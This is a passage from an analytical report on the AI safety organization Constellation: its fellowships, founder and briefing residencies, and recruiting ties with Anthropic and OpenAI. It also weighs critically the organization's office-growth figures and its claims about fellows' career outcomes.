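The Visiting Researcher Program is now called the Visiting Fellowship. It lasts three to six months, up from eight weeks, and a new group starts every quarter. The terms in Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* are otherwise close to those of 2024. Fellows get housing, travel, meals and a desk, but no stipend. No activities are compulsory, but Constellation expects fellows to come in at least three days a week on average. *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation due June 13* explains that the fellowship suits people from outside the Bay Area who already have funding and either have a mentor or can direct their own work. Nobody can stay for more than six months in any two years.

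In the summer of 2026, Constellation and Kairos, another organization that runs AI safety training, held a three-month program called the Generator Residency. It was for people who would rather run things than do research, such as program managers, chiefs of staff and founders. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, which announced the program, argues that capable young people go into research even when it doesn't suit them, because research fellowships offer a clear career path and managers have nothing similar.

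The residency had 27 participants, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Some helped university groups or worked as chiefs of staff at new organizations. Two were preparing a three-day workshop for experienced professionals thinking of moving into AI safety. By November, Larkin listed two new programs that had come out of the residency: a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. It is too early to say whether either will last.

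Constellation also had an incubator, which gave new organizations office space, operational support and access to its network. The current version is the Founders Residency, and the next three to six teams are due to work in the building from 11 January to 2 July 2027. Constellation charges the founders nothing and takes no share of their companies, but it doesn't fund them either. It expects most teams to arrive with funding, and can introduce the others to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. Each team can bring up to four people and has a Constellation staff member to advise it. The residency has no curriculum, and most teams should move out when it ends.

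Founders get much the same help as ARC Evals did when it was starting, but they have to apply and can stay only for a fixed period. Constellation argues that AI safety organizations benefit from being close together, as technology companies do in Silicon Valley, because they can share staff and learn things that nobody writes down. This is a reasonable argument for new organizations, but people who work so close together may also adopt one another's opinions.

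Through the Senior Briefings Program, the least visible of its current programs, Constellation arranges visits for senior decision-makers from outside the field who want to learn about the risks of AI. The program's manager, Ada Lin, spent more than ten years in civil rights work, much of it on prison conditions, and her colleague Iris Liao was a litigator. Constellation does not name the visitors, so outsiders can't tell how senior they are or whether they did anything differently afterwards.

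### Working with Anthropic and OpenAI

The team that supports Astra also supports the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship. Anthropic calls Constellation its "official recruiting partner" for the Fellows Program. Constellation manages the applications and interviews, and runs the Berkeley workspace where many of the fellows spend their four months. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that its fellowship would run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI offers its fellows desks at Constellation and directs questions about applications to a Constellation email address (OpenAI, 2026).

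Anthropic says it wants to hire some of its fellows. It looks for people who would be interested in a full-time job there, and more than 40 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts received an offer. Constellation runs the applications, so it does part of Anthropic's recruitment. It is unclear how much say Constellation has in the final choice of fellows.

Constellation calls itself independent, and it is in the sense that no AI company is known to own it or sit on its board. But some of its programs and many of the people in its office depend on the two companies' cooperation, so it would have something to lose if it fell out with either. This matters more for Constellation than for an ordinary recruiter because some of the organizations in its building evaluate AI models or work on policy, and may need to criticize the companies that make the models.

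Still, there are good reasons for the arrangement. The companies have experienced safety researchers who can mentor fellows, and a fellow at Constellation can hear from people outside the company every day. Anthropic's fellows mostly use models and tools that are available to outsiders, and OpenAI's fellows have no access to its internal systems. Both companies expect their fellows to produce research, which in Anthropic's case is usually public. Working with two competitors also makes Constellation less dependent on either one, though no less dependent on the industry as a whole.

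### The office since 2023

The office has grown, but it is hard to say by how much because Constellation has counted different things. In May 2025 it was hosting over 100 people a week and had a core staff of about 20. That August, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* (2025) offered fellows contact with about 150 "network participants". By 2026 Constellation was reporting more than 300 a week, sometimes as visitors and sometimes as visits.

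These numbers don't show that attendance tripled. A hundred people who each come in three days a week make 300 visits, so the office could have gone from the 2025 figure to the 2026 one without anyone new arriving. It probably did get busier, given the larger staff and the new programs.

Good Ventures counted roughly 20 organizations at Constellation in May 2023, and Constellation now says it hosts more than 25, spread over seven floors. They work on alignment, control, model evaluation, governance and policy. Constellation also hosts individual visitors from universities, governments and AI companies, and has charged fees for desks outside its main programs.

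In December 2025 The Guardian visited AI safety groups at the address that Cause IQ gives for Constellation. Their shared address shows how much of the field now works in one place, though not all of them were necessarily renting from Constellation.

Constellation holds weekly seminars and occasional larger events. Its policy workshop in August 2024 lasted several days, and participants discussed memos on how to regulate the most advanced AI systems. In November 2025 it held a one-day workshop where people from industry could ask safety researchers questions.

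### Claims about results

Constellation's main evidence that its programs work is that over 80 percent of the first Astra cohort now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the cohort had 20 people, that is at least 17 of them, and each person accounts for five percentage points, so the result could change considerably if two or three took jobs outside AI safety.

The wording has also changed. In August 2025 Constellation said that over 80 percent had "transitioned" to full-time jobs at top AI safety organizations. Later it said they were currently working in such jobs, while *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd* reports that 80 percent found such jobs after Astra. Somebody who took a job in 2024 and has since left the field would count under some versions but not others. Constellation doesn't explain in its calls for applications who did the counting, or when.

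A more serious problem is that the figure doesn't account for what the fellows would have done without Astra. Constellation chose people who wanted to work in AI safety and seemed likely to be good at it. Larkin cites an estimate that selective full-time programs in the field accept between 3 and 10 percent of applicants. If Astra was that selective in 2023, it picked its 20 fellows from between 200 and 670 people, and many of the fellows would have done well anyway. If, for example, 12 of the 17 would have found similar jobs without Astra, the program made the difference for only five people, though that might still be worth the money.

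Some former fellows describe more specifically what Astra did for them. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Kokotajlo through the program, and the scenario they started there became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years. They also helped found the AI Futures Project, which published it. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Aryan Bhatt, whom Shlegeris advised, now leads a team at Redwood. These accounts make it plausible that Astra changed some careers, but Constellation chose them for an advertisement and probably left out fellows who didn't benefit.

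Similar doubts apply to research. Constellation says some papers exist only because their authors met in its office, but it does not name those papers. One of the four papers it features is *Subliminal Learning*, on how one language model can pass its traits to another through data that seems unrelated to them. Anthropic lists it as a project of its own fellows. Both organizations may deserve some credit, but anyone adding up the two programs' results could easily count the paper twice.

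Constellation could learn more about Astra's effect by comparing the careers of fellows with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. It mentions neither such a comparison nor an outside evaluation in its calls for applications.
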